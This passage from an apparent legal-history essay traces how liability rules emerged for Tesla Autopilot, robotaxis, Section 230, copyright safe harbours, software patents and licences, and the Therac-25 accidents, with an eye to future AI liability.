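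Of these settlements, the Mendoza settlement, reported in September 2026, was probably the biggest loss for case law. Genesis Mendoza Martinez died when his Model S hit a fire engine at about 70 miles per hour. His family alleged that he had trusted Autopilot because of what Tesla and Musk said about it. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria let most of this claim go ahead in May 2025, finding the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading". The Benavides plaintiffs had lost their misrepresentation claim because they were bystanders. The Mendoza family alleged that the driver himself had believed the advertising, so theirs was a much better case for deciding whether a company is liable for overselling its software. Other lawyers can still cite Chhabria's opinion, but it assumes that the family's allegations were true.

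A single informative verdict can reduce the number of later ones. The Miami verdict gave lawyers on both sides the same new evidence of what a jury might do, which should have brought their predictions of later results closer together and made them readier to settle. It also raised the stakes, which gives sides that still disagree more reason to go to trial. The settlements suggest that the first effect has been stronger so far.

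### Who gains from leaving the law unclear

Parameswaran and Samuel expect plaintiffs to avoid legal clarity, but in these suits the defendant paid to settle. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, thinks the purpose of settling is to keep evidence sealed and stop any one case from helping the next plaintiff.

The model may still be right about the underlying incentive, because it deals with firms held back by legal uncertainty. Tesla already sells its software in every state, so uncertainty restrains it very little, while a clear ruling that the design is defective could be expensive across a very large number of cars. In general, the side that prefers the status quo gains most from avoiding a ruling.

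A defendant that faces many suits also stands to lose more from a trial than it can gain. Tesla's win in Riverside did not stop other families from suing and making the same arguments. After a loss, plaintiffs' lawyers demand more to settle, and in some states the company may not be able to contest the issues it lost when other plaintiffs sue.

The settlements are weaker evidence than they seem that Tesla wants to avoid rulings. Both sides must agree to settle, and the Benavides plaintiffs would have accepted $60 million before the verdict. A bereaved family has one claim and usually little use for a precedent. A company trying to avoid a ruling would pay more than a claim was worth, but nobody outside the deals knows whether Tesla did. Tesla has also sought rulings when it thought its chances were good. It appealed the Banner case over punitive damages and won, and that decision is still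 its most useful precedent.

Regulators have changed Autopilot more than precedent has. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks on drivers' attention, after a federal investigation and before any jury had found Autopilot defective. The Benavides plaintiffs accused Tesla of delaying those changes until the government forced it to act.

### Waymo's few claims

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has deployed its cars cautiously. It opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded city by city, limiting its cars to areas it has mapped and tested. Its service has had the kind of geographic limit that the Benavides plaintiffs wanted from Tesla since it began.

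A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. It found nine claims for property damage and two for injury, compared with about 78 and 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. At that rate, 250 million miles would bring about 20 injury claims. If 3% of those reached trial, the expected number of trials would be less than one. Some people do sue, including a San Francisco cyclist who said in 2025 that a passenger had opened a Waymo's door into her path. But a company with so few claims can go years without a ruling on what it owes the public.

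This is the clearest support so far for the claim that caution keeps cases out of court. Losing those cases seems to do little harm, because most of them would have come from injuries that didn't happen. A less careful Waymo also seems unlikely to have produced much law, since Tesla's many more crashes have left the central question about Autopilot open.

Other companies' driverless cars have killed or badly injured people, and those disputes ended in private too. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of a test car killing her in Arizona in 2018. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to a woman whom one of its cars had dragged along a San Francisco street in 2023. Tesla can tell a jury that the driver should have been watching. A robotaxi has no driver, so the company running it cannot use that defence and has more reason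 to settle before a judge can rule.

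## Internet services: court rulings, Section 230 and copyright safe harbours

The Autopilot suits are seven years old, and their main question is still open. Disputes over what people say and copy online began more than thirty years ago, which is long enough to see who sued first, whether judges or legislators settled each question, and how long the answers lasted. After a handful of trial court rulings, Congress wrote a very different rule for each subject.

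### The service that screened its posts

In the early 1990s, companies such as CompuServe and Prodigy let subscribers read and write on message boards. If a subscriber defamed somebody, the victim might want to sue the company as well as the writer. American courts could treat the company like a newspaper, which was as liable as its authors, or like a newsstand or bookshop, which was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was selling. *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* (Kosseff, 2023) links the bookshop rule to a 1959 Supreme Court decision against a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for obscene books they had not read. The justices feared that the ordinance would lead shops to stock only books they had inspected.

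The first online test was *Cubby v. CompuServe*, in which a newsletter on a CompuServe forum had allegedly defamed a competitor. In 1991 a federal judge in New York ruled for CompuServe, comparing it to a newsstand because it had little control over the newsletter and the plaintiffs had not shown that it knew the newsletter's contents.

Prodigy was more cautious. It advertised itself as a family service, published rules for posts, ran software that caught offensive words, and appointed moderators who could delete messages. In October 1994 someone used its finance board to accuse the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued for $200 million, and in May 1995 a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to control what people posted.

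Prodigy's caution turned an ordinary libel claim into a test case on whether screening posts creates liability, and Prodigy lost. Any company that knew of both rulings had reason to stop looking at posts. Stratton Oakmont and Prodigy settled that October, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

### Two statutes in one act

Three weeks after the Prodigy ruling, the Senate voted 84 to 16 for the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Christopher Cox, then a Republican congressman, thought the bill would wreck the internet. Cox's *Section 230* cites a study that found 52% of the senators who voted for the bill had no internet connection. He and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced an alternative on 30 June 1995, five weeks after the ruling. The House of Representatives added it to a telecommunications bill by 420 votes to 4, without holding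 a hearing on it.

A committee of both houses then put the two proposals into one act, and President Clinton signed it on 8 February 1996. Cox and Wyden's part became Section 230. It bars treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posts, and it protects services from liability for removing objectionable material in good faith.

Kosseff shows that the committee changed the bill without explanation. It deleted a ban on federal regulation of internet content, which Cox had presented as one of the bill's two purposes, and added a bar on state lawsuits that conflict with the section. It also replaced "an" with "another", so that a service is protected only for content that somebody else created. This change matters to chatbot makers because their own systems write the answers.

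### Reno v. ACLU

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and 19 other plaintiffs challenged the ban on indecent material on the day Clinton signed it. The lawsuit was strategic litigation, planned to defeat the statute before anybody enforced it. The plaintiffs included Planned Parenthood, Human Rights Watch and the operator of a safer-sex website. All of them published plainly valuable material that a prosecutor might call indecent. The Supreme Court struck the ban down in June 1997, less than 17 months after it became law.

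Upsolve's challenge to New York's licensing rules, by contrast, is nearly five years old. The ACLU's case moved faster largely because Congress had expected a challenge and written a fast track into the act, with a panel of three trial judges and a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The ACLU also had a specific law to challenge, unlike a company that wants to learn its duty of care before anyone is hurt.

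The Supreme Court left Section 230 in place. Congress had passed two laws on the same subject in the same act, and one lasted 16 months while Section 230 has lasted thirty years. Neither received much expert scrutiny in Congress, and people can cite the act as evidence either that legislators understand new technology or that they don't.

### How one appeals court widened the statute

In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with jokes about the dead and told buyers to call a Seattle man, Kenneth Zeran, who knew nothing about it. Zeran received many abusive calls and death threats. AOL removed the first advertisement, but others appeared. He sued AOL, arguing that once he had complained, it was like a newsstand that knows what it is selling.

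The Fourth Circuit, the first federal appeals court to interpret Section 230, rejected his argument in 1997. The judges thought that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anybody complained about, and would avoid screening posts because what they learned could make them liable. Kosseff notes that the text also allowed a narrower reading, under which a service that knew about a harmful post would be liable. Other courts quickly adopted the Fourth Circuit's broader reading, and a House committee endorsed it in 2002. The endorsement is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1996, but it shows that legislators with the power to correct the courts were content with their interpretation.

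Section 230 left open whether internet services could still be held liable under the newsstand rule, which makes distributors liable for defamatory material they knew or had reason to know about. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a Fourth Circuit panel held that they could not, and most other courts followed.

### Early certainty or a missing duty of care

Cox argues that the statute's legal certainty allowed companies to build businesses on what users write, and that without it a review site could be sued over every complaint about a restaurant. Danielle Citron, the law professor to whom Kosseff was replying, has long proposed that services should have the protection only if they take reasonable care. Her side argues that Section 230 stopped judges from working out what reasonable care is, because they had to dismiss the suits that would have raised the question.

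Both readings depend on what courts would have done without the statute. The Prodigy ruling would probably not have survived. In 1999 New York's highest court held, under ordinary state law, that Prodigy was not the publisher of vulgar and threatening messages that somebody had sent in a teenager's name. Judges were therefore correcting the problem within about four years, though only in one state. Courts elsewhere would probably have settled on something close to the newsstand rule. The European Union adopted a version of that rule by statute in 2000, making a service that hosts posts liable only if it knows about illegal material and fails to remove it promptly. Large platforms have operated there ever since, which suggests that user-written sites can survive such a rule, although most of those platforms started in the United States under Section 230.

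The harm to case law is easier to see, because for two decades judges dismissed most suits against online services at an early stage. No company had to withhold a feature, settle or buy a licence to avoid a ruling on its duty of care. Section 230 therefore reduced the supply of case law in this field far more than caution could have, and the companies it protected were often not cautious. Cox himself accepts that some courts went too far and shielded sites that seemed complicit in crimes. His example is Backpage, a classified advertising site that hosted advertisements for sex. In 2016 it won an appeal against young women who said that traffickers had sold them through the site, and in 2018 Congress amended Section 230 to allow some suits over sex trafficking.

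The Supreme Court had a chance to define the limits of Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, sued Google, arguing that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. At the hearing, Justice Kagan said the justices were not the country's leading experts on the internet. In May 2023 the Court sent the case back without interpreting the law, because another ruling that day had left the family with little or no claim.

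### Suits over design

Plaintiffs eventually avoided Section 230 by suing over how a service works instead of what its users post. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit against Snap, whose app let users put their speed on a photograph. Two boys had died in a car travelling at more than 110 miles per hour, and their parents blamed the app for encouraging such driving. The court held that the claim concerned Snap's own design.

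In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against social media companies within a day of each other. The New Mexico jury held Meta liable for unfair trade practices over what it had told the public about safety. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms defectively and failed to warn users. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) describes testimony that Meta let an account collect 16 reports of predatory behaviour before it faced a ban. The article prematurely concludes that Section 230 gives no protection against design claims. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's posts and videos. The argument is serious, because an endless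 feed would not be addictive without content.

The Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's early appeals in August 2026 without ruling on that argument. The judges said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not protect a company from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026) puts the number of suits that could go ahead at about 2,400, while Katz's *Meta, TikTok, Google Must Face 3,000+ Addiction Lawsuits* (2026) puts it above 3,000. Four days later, MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported that the company had asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let the state sue over addictive design.

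A trial of claims by four states began in Oakland that month, and Meta settled in the second week. According to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), the deal covers 47 states and came before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had testified. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). That is about a month of Meta's revenue. The company also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, no notifications during school hours, age checks, and limits on "like" counts.

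The settlement sets no precedent on Section 230 or on the duty of care, but its terms resemble a child safety statute and will apply in most of the country. Meta (2026) called them "a new industry standard" and urged TikTok and YouTube to follow. If those companies do, the terms could become industry custom, although Congress did not vote on them and no judge has decided whether the law requires them.

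### The video recorder

Copyright law took a different route, which began before the internet. In November 1976 the film studio Universal sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. Litman (2015), in *Campbell at 21/Sony at 31*, explains that the suit also named a viewer, William Griffiths, a client of Universal's own law firm who had agreed to be a defendant. Universal wanted no money from him, but its lawyers thought they needed a viewer who had broken the law in order to hold Sony responsible for helping.

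Congress had passed a new Copyright Act three weeks earlier, after twenty years of work, but the Act did not address the question. Litman's research into the hearings shows that legislators assumed people could copy for their own use. One congressman asked whether a bill on sound recordings would stop his son taping songs off the radio, and a Copyright Office official told him it would not. Nobody suggested that the makers of copying machines might be liable, so Congress wrote no rule for them.

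Sony won in the trial court in 1979 and lost on appeal in 1981. Between that loss and the Supreme Court's decision in January 1984, Congress held seven hearings and considered nine bills without passing any. Most Supreme Court justices at first leaned towards Universal, but Justice Stevens persuaded enough of them for Sony to win by five votes to four. He was worried partly by the size of the penalties, which started at $200 for each work copied. If each of the four million Betamax owners had taped one programme, the penalties would have totalled at least $800 million.

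The Court held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use, and that a company could sell a copying machine with substantial lawful uses. That result has lasted, but some of the reasoning has not. Stevens had written that noncommercial copying was presumptively fair and commercial copying presumptively unfair. The next year the Court used the second presumption against *The Nation*, a magazine that had quoted about 300 words of Gerald Ford's memoirs, and lower courts applied it to biographers and parodists. A rule written for a case about home viewers thus harmed writers who had no part in that case. The Court dropped both presumptions in 1994, ten years after it had introduced them.

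### From Netcom to Grokster

Early online services faced copyright claims as well as libel claims. In 1993 a Florida judge held the operator of a small message board, who said he had not known about the infringement, liable for *Playboy* photographs that subscribers had uploaded. Two years later, Scientology organisations sued a former minister for posting the church's texts, and also sued Netcom, the company that connected the message board he used to the internet. Judge Ronald Whyte reasoned that Netcom had not itself infringed, since its computers copied every message automatically, but that it could be liable for helping if it knew about the infringing posts and left them up. The case later settled.

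Whyte's opinion bound no other court, but in 1998 a House committee drafting a safe harbour for online services wrote that it was essentially codifying his result. Under the statute as passed, a service that hosts users' files owes no damages for infringing files if it doesn't know about the infringement, removes files when a copyright owner complains, cuts off repeat infringers, and does not profit from infringement it could control. Zeran had asked the Fourth Circuit for a similar rule, and the court had refused.

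Napster, which helped people find and copy music on each other's computers, did not qualify. Record companies sued it in December 1999, and in 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that the Sony ruling did not protect a company that knew of specific infringing files and could block them. Napster's successors, including Grokster, therefore used software without a central index, so that they could say they neither knew what users copied nor could stop them. Two courts accepted this defence.

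In 2004 senators proposed a bill to make companies liable for encouraging copyright infringement. Marybeth Peters, the head of the US Copyright Office, supported it, but it stalled. The following year the Supreme Court unanimously created much the same rule, holding that a company that promotes its product as a way to infringe is liable for its users' infringement. Authors also sued Google in 2005 over the library books it scanned for Google Books, and the Second Circuit ruled for Google in 2015.

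### Companies that did not live to see the answer

Google could pay for ten years of litigation, but Litman argues that copyright owners have used uncertainty about the law to sue some new businesses into bankruptcy before any court could decide whether those businesses were legal.

ReplayTV was a digital recorder that skipped advertisements automatically and let owners send programmes to one another. Television networks and studios sued its maker, SonicBlue, in 2001. SonicBlue filed for bankruptcy in March 2003, and the buyer of the ReplayTV business dropped both features from new models. No court decided whether skipping advertisements was lawful. The Ninth Circuit partly answered that question ten years later, when it refused to block a similar feature from Dish Network, a satellite broadcaster with billions of dollars in revenue.

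Universal Music sued Veoh, a video site much like YouTube, in 2007. In September 2009 the trial judge ruled that the statutory safe harbour protected Veoh, but the company was bankrupt by February 2010, and the appeals court did not uphold the ruling until December 2011. Universal had also sued Veoh's investors, which would have made it harder for the company to raise money for its defence. The media group Viacom brought a similar suit against YouTube in 2007, but YouTube survived because Google owned it.

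The suit against Veoh produced a precedent useful to other services, and the suit against ROSS produced one useful to copyright owners, so case law can develop even when the company that was sued does not survive. But a start-up's investors will consider Veoh's bankruptcy as well as the ruling, and they may prefer to fund companies that are unlikely to be sued.

The safe harbour was expensive to use because its conditions depended on facts. Whether Veoh knew about particular clips, and how far it could control them, took two years of discovery and argument. Section 230 has almost no conditions, so a judge can often apply it on a motion to dismiss. Citron's proposal to require "reasonable care" would let courts develop the duty that Section 230 has kept them from developing, but small services would have to prove their care in litigation as expensive as Veoh's, which Meta could afford more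 easily. Congress could reduce the cost with fixed damages or a simple list of required safeguards, though the list might require the wrong ones.

### The four yardsticks

The table measures speed from the first suit on each question.

| Question | What settled it | Speed | Has it lasted? | Who bore the cost | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a service liable for users' posts? | Section 230, 1996 | About 5 years | Yes, with an exception added in 2018 | People harmed by posts, such as Zeran | Harm from the service's own design |
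| Can Congress ban indecent posts? | *Reno v. ACLU*, 1997 | Under 17 months | Yes | Advocacy groups and taxpayers | Narrower laws, such as age checks for pornography sites |
| What care does a service owe people harmed through it? | Nothing yet | Still open after 30 years | – | Injured users, and lately Meta | Nearly everything |
| May viewers record television? | *Sony*, 1984 | 7 years | The result, but not all the reasoning | Universal and Sony | Companies that know about or encourage infringement |
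| Is a host liable for users' infringing files? | Safe harbour, 1998 | About 5 years | Yes | Small hosts such as Veoh, and owners who must find the copies | How much a host may know |
| Is file-sharing software legal? | *Grokster*, 2005 | 5½ years | Yes | Record companies, film studios and the start-ups they sued | What counts as encouragement |
| May a company scan books for search? | *Google Books*, 2015, in one circuit | 10 years | Yes | Google and the Authors Guild | The rest of the country |

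The two statutes that set liability rules were only slightly faster than *Grokster*. They look much faster if measured from when Congress noticed the problem, since Section 230 became law less than nine months after the Prodigy ruling. Rules made by courts and by Congress don't differ much in durability either, because almost everything in the table has lasted. Cox regards Section 230's long life as a success, but Citron thinks the law has protected the wrong companies.

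The two methods differ most in who bore the losses. The companies that fought for court rulings on copying bore the losses themselves, and some went out of business. Under Section 230, the services lost very little, and the harm fell on people like Zeran, who could not find the anonymous poster or hold AOL liable.

### What each needed from the other

In *Happy Birthday Statute of Anne*, Ninth Circuit judge McKeown (2010) compares the making of copyright law to a dance between courts and Congress in which it is unclear who leads. The paper gives two older examples of courts acting first. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the perforated paper rolls in player pianos did not infringe the copyright in the music. A year later Congress gave composers the right to be paid and set the fee at two cents. In 1968 and 1974 the Court held that cable companies could retransmit television programmes without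 permission. In 1976 Congress let them continue but made them pay into a fund.

In the 1968 case, the government asked the justices for a compromise of that kind, and they replied that only Congress could provide one. Justice Fortas complained that the dispute called "not for the judgment of Solomon but for the dexterity of Houdini." A court can usually decide only whether a use infringes, whereas a legislature can set a price for it. The judges in the AI training suits face much the same limit.

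Wu (2004), in *Copyright's Communications Policy*, finds that in these episodes judges were reluctant to let established industries use copyright against rivals with better technology, and that Congress then arranged for copyright holders to be paid. The order probably mattered, because once the Court had ruled for the cable companies, broadcasters and studios had to bargain in Congress while cable kept growing. If the Court had ruled the other way, the cable companies would have needed legislation, and they had less money and fewer allies in Congress. Early rulings therefore determine which side has to seek legislation, as well as what the law is in the meantime.

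The Sony ruling worked in this way too. In the 1992 negotiations over digital audio recorders, legislators insisted on protecting people who copied music at home, and the record companies agreed because, Litman writes, the Court's decision had already left them little to lose by agreeing.

Courts have relied on Congress for nationwide rules and have then decided how far those rules reach. When neither Congress nor the courts act, a question can stay open for decades, as the limits of Section 230 have. Congress has made only one important amendment to the section, and the Supreme Court passed up its best chance to interpret it.

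Litman's history of the 1976 act also suggests that legislatures, like courts, suffer from a shortage of cases. Congress dealt with the uses that interested parties raised and overlooked the rest, including the video recorder. Legislators, unlike judges, can call witnesses before anyone is hurt, but they are just as unlikely to hear about a service that a company quietly withheld.

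## Software: copyright, patents and liability for defects

Congress dealt with software piecemeal. A short amendment in 1980 settled that copyright covers computer programs but left judges to decide how far that protection extends. Congress never decided whether software could be patented, so the courts did, and they have changed their position more than once. In 1984 Congress passed a separate statute to protect chip designs, which hardly anyone has used. Nobody has settled how careful a software maker must be, and this is the nearest precedent for the claim that caution keeps legal duties undefined.

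### Copyright: one amendment and forty years of cases

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself or a method of operation. Programs fit this distinction badly because a program is both a text and a working part of a machine. Congress gave the problem to a commission of experts and in 1980 enacted nearly all of its proposed wording. Litman (1989), in *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change*, calls this a notable exception to the usual procedure, in which the affected industries negotiate copyright bills among themselves. She argues that these negotiations give copyright owners broad rights and everybody else narrow exceptions, and that the exceptions stop fitting once the technology changes.

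The 1980 exception for people who use programs was narrow too. The experts had proposed letting any "rightful possessor" of a copy load it into a computer and keep a backup. Congress changed this to "owner", and software companies wrote licences under which customers did not own their copies. In 1993 the Ninth Circuit held that a repair company had infringed copyright by switching on a customer's computer, because this copied the operating system into memory and the customer didn't own its copy. Congress fixed the problem for repairers in 1998.

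The larger question was how far copyright protection extends beyond a program's code. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), a programmer had written software to run a dental laboratory, and a manager at the laboratory had written his own version in another programming language. The Third Circuit ruled for the programmer. It treated the purpose of running a dental laboratory as the idea and nearly everything else, including the program's overall structure, as protected expression.

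The Second Circuit rejected that approach in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). An Altai employee had copied about 30% of one program from the code of his former employer, Computer Associates. When Altai found out, it had programmers who had never seen that code rewrite the program. The judges broke Computer Associates' program into levels, from its general purpose down to individual instructions. At each level they removed ideas, anything required for efficiency or compatibility, and anything already in the public domain. They then compared what remained with Altai's rewritten program. Altai won on the new version. Its caution had not prevented litigation over that version, but the rewrite gave the court a much better opportunity to decide what a rival may copy than the copied code would have.

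Lotus sued Borland in 1990 for copying the menus of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, which Borland had done so that customers could switch to its own spreadsheet without learning new commands. Lotus won in the trial court, but in 1995 the First Circuit held that the menus were a method of operation, which copyright does not protect. The Supreme Court split four to four in January 1996, which left the First Circuit's ruling in place but set no national precedent. Borland had sold its spreadsheet business two years earlier, so the win came too late to help the product.

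The Supreme Court did not return to the question for 25 years. When Google built the Android phone system, it copied about 11,500 lines of the Java programming language's interface, the commands programmers use to call ready-made code. Oracle, which owned Java, sued in 2010. Judge Alsup, who later ruled on Anthropic's use of books, held in 2012 that copyright did not cover the interface. The appeals court reversed him, a jury then found fair use, and the appeals court reversed that too. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to two that the copying was fair use. It assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the interface, so that question is still open.

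Rosen (1984), in *A Common Law for the Ages of Intellectual Property*, expected judges to be good at this work. He thought they should update the law themselves, because the main task is to decide whether a new thing is like an old one. One of his examples is an 1884 case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The defendant argued that a camera merely records nature. The Supreme Court found that the photographer was an author because of what he had done, such as posing Wilde and arranging the light.

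Software was harder because judges could compare it with too many things, and the comparison they chose almost decided the case. The Third Circuit compared a program's structure to the plot of a book, which copyright protects, while the First Circuit compared menus to the buttons on a video recorder, which it doesn't protect.

The law developed slowly because the courts of appeals disagreed and the Supreme Court twice had the central question before it without answering it. Caution had little to do with the delay, since Borland and Google both copied while the law was unclear and could afford to defend themselves.

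### Patents: the courts change their minds

The Patent Act covers "any new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter." The courts changed what those words meant for software without Congress amending them.

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) the Supreme Court refused a patent on a way of converting numbers from one binary format to another, because the patent would in effect have covered the mathematics. The justices suggested that Congress consider the question, but Congress did not settle it. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981) the Court allowed a patent on a process for curing rubber in which a computer kept recalculating when to open the mould. In *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial* (1998) the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, accepted a patent on a computer system for managing pooled mutual funds, holding that it was enough for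 the system to produce a useful result.

*Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) reversed much of this. Alice owned patents on using a computer as an intermediary to ensure that both sides of a trade could pay. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was an abstract idea, and that carrying it out on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. Lower courts then invalidated many other software patents. An inventor who had applied for a patent in 1999, relying on *State Street*, could lose it with years left to run.

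Ponzetto and Fernandez's model predicts that court-made rules will move around the best rule without settling on it. The law on software patents fits that description, but the model leaves out what each change cost people who had invested relying on the previous ruling. A lack of cases wasn't the problem here either. In 2007, before Alice had sued, CLS Bank went to court to ask for a declaration that Alice's patents were invalid.

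Congress made only limited changes. After *State Street*, it gave companies a defence if they had already been using a patented business method, and in 2011 it set up a temporary procedure for challenging patents on financial methods. Neither law changed what can be patented.

### A statute for chips that hardly anyone uses

The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, by contrast, is a detailed statute for a single technology. Manufacturers build up a chip's layers using a set of stencil-like patterns called a mask work. By 1983 a leading design cost $40 million to $50 million, and a rival could copy it in three to six months for $50,000 to $100,000, according to *The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act* (Kasch, 1993). Patents rarely covered the layout, and in 1977 the Copyright Office refused to register Intel's chips because they were useful objects.

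Intel and its allies then went to Congress. A 1979 hearing in San Jose showed that the industry was divided. Some companies feared that a new law would ban reverse engineering, which means taking a rival's product apart to learn how it works. The bill stalled for years. The final act protects an original mask work for ten years but lets a rival copy it for study and use the lessons in an original design of its own. A House committee staff member recalled in a National Academies Press volume that the industry itself had proposed this exception.

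Lawyers expected many lawsuits under the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. Hsieh (2018), in *A Bridge Between Copyright and Patent Law*, found two that courts had decided in 34 years, and mentions a third, which a chip maker brought in 1995. In *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices*, AMD produced records of fifteen months of research to show that it had reverse-engineered Brooktree's graphics chip. The jury could infer that the records documented AMD's failures, and that AMD copied the design as soon as it understood it. Brooktree won $26 million, partly for patent infringement, and an appeals court upheld the award in 1992. In *Altera v. Clear Logic*, a jury awarded $30.6 million against Clear Logic, which used data files that customers had generated with Altera's software to make cheaper compatible chips. The Ninth Circuit upheld that judgment in 2005, three years after Clear Logic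 filed for bankruptcy.

One possible explanation for the silence is that the Act deterred piracy. Kasch doubts that there was much to deter, since one of the main examples of piracy at the 1979 hearing was, on his analysis, legitimate reverse engineering. He also argues that copying soon became impractical because manufacturing processes grew so complicated that a company with a photograph of a rival's chip still had to do a great deal of engineering to make the copy work. Hsieh adds that the exception for reverse engineering may be broad enough to defeat the rule, and cites the legal scholar Thomas Hoeren's view that chip companies went back to patents and copyright.

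Another explanation, which both writers mention, is that companies avoided an untried and ambiguous law. This is very close to the claim about AI, because the law stayed unclear as long as its ambiguity kept companies from suing. Two large awards have partly tested this explanation. Kasch thought that Brooktree's $26 million would ease the fear, and Hsieh thought that Altera's win would revive the Act, but neither award led to more than a trickle of suits. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, the awards should have attracted more. Companies probably had little reason to use the Act, whether or not they understood it. Few even registered their designs, with little more than 1,000 registrations between 2008 and 2012, according to JD Supra's *The War That Never Happened*.

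### How licence terms took the place of a duty of care

A company that sells goods in the United States normally makes an unwritten promise that they are fit for ordinary use. The Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have enacted with small variations, lets the seller cancel that promise with conspicuous wording and limit the buyer's remedy to a refund. Courts have mostly applied the same rules to packaged software.

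Suppose a company can fix a bug for $100,000. It has 2,000 customers, each of whom has a 1% chance of losing $20,000 because of the bug. The expected loss is $400,000, so under the Hand formula the company would be negligent if it didn't fix the bug. But if its licence limits damages to the $500 price, it expects to refund about 20 customers, at a cost of $10,000. It then has no legal reason to fix the bug, though it might do so to keep its customers.

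Judges hesitated at first to enforce licence terms packaged with software. In 1991 the Third Circuit refused to enforce terms printed on a software box, because the buyer and seller had already made their deal by telephone. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that the buyer found inside the box, since he could have returned the program. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a building contractor had used Timberline's program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already sent a newer version to some other customers who had run into the problem. Washington's highest court still enforced the licence's clause limiting damages to the price of the program.

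Courts therefore heard plenty of software disputes, but they decided whether the customer had accepted the terms and seldom had to ask whether the company had been careful. The rulings gave companies a clear rule, which encouraged them to write good contracts.

The economic loss rule, which Niblett and colleagues traced through the construction industry, could still defeat claims by people who had never accepted a licence. Hou-Tex, an oil company, drilled a dry well and blamed a bug in the mapping program that its geological contractor had used. It had no contract with the software company, so no licence bound it, but in 2000 a Texas appeals court rejected its negligence claim because the loss was purely financial. If an AI agent deletes a business's files or places a ruinous order, the business will probably face the same two obstacles, the licence terms and the economic loss rule.

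A 1999 model statute was meant to make software licences easier to enforce, but only Virginia and Maryland adopted it, and a few other states passed laws to block it. In 2009 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, took the opposite approach. It proposed that software companies should not be able to disclaim responsibility for serious hidden defects they knew about, but courts have made little use of the proposal.

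None of this explains why there is also little case law on physical injury. A licence can't bind a bystander, and under the Uniform Commercial Code courts presume that limits on damages for injuries from consumer goods are unfair. People injured by software could sue, and some did.

### The Therac-25

In the 1980s Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25. It treated patients with either an electron beam, which magnets spread out to a safe strength, or X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a target. Earlier machines had hardware locks to prevent the strong beam from reaching a patient directly. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL removed many of these locks and relied on software that one programmer had written over several years.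 The company's safety analysis excluded software errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason for the figure.

Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave massive overdoses to six people. The best-understood accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, and changed it to "e" for electrons. If she did this within about eight seconds, part of the program missed the change. The machine moved its equipment into position for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays. The first patient should have received 180 rads of radiation and may have received as many as 25,000. He died five months later, and the second Tyler patient died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out the cause with the operator's help, practising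 until he could type fast enough to reproduce the error.

The first victim, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, who lost a breast and the use of her arm, had sued in the autumn of 1985. By Hager's account, AECL had official notice of her suit in November, though the company said it heard only the following March. After the first Tyler accident, Hager asked AECL whether it knew of any other overdoses, and its staff said it did not, although her suit was pending.

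The Marietta suit ended in a settlement, and so did one by the survivors of the last patient, who died after an overdose in Yakima, Washington. In one of the Therac-25 suits, the lawyers tried to question the programmer under oath, but the parties settled first. No court appears to have decided whether AECL had been careless. A ruling would have been useful because other companies were also replacing hardware locks with software and needed to know whether a careful maker could do so.

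A precedent could not have saved the Therac-25's patients, because all six overdoses happened within twenty months and a suit seldom gets to trial that fast. Regulators acted faster once they knew. Texas officials told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the Tyler accidents, and in May 1986 the FDA declared the machine defective. It then rejected or questioned successive repair plans until AECL agreed to add independent hardware protection. The FDA's weakness was that only manufacturers and importers had to report injuries, until a 1990 law extended the duty to hospitals.

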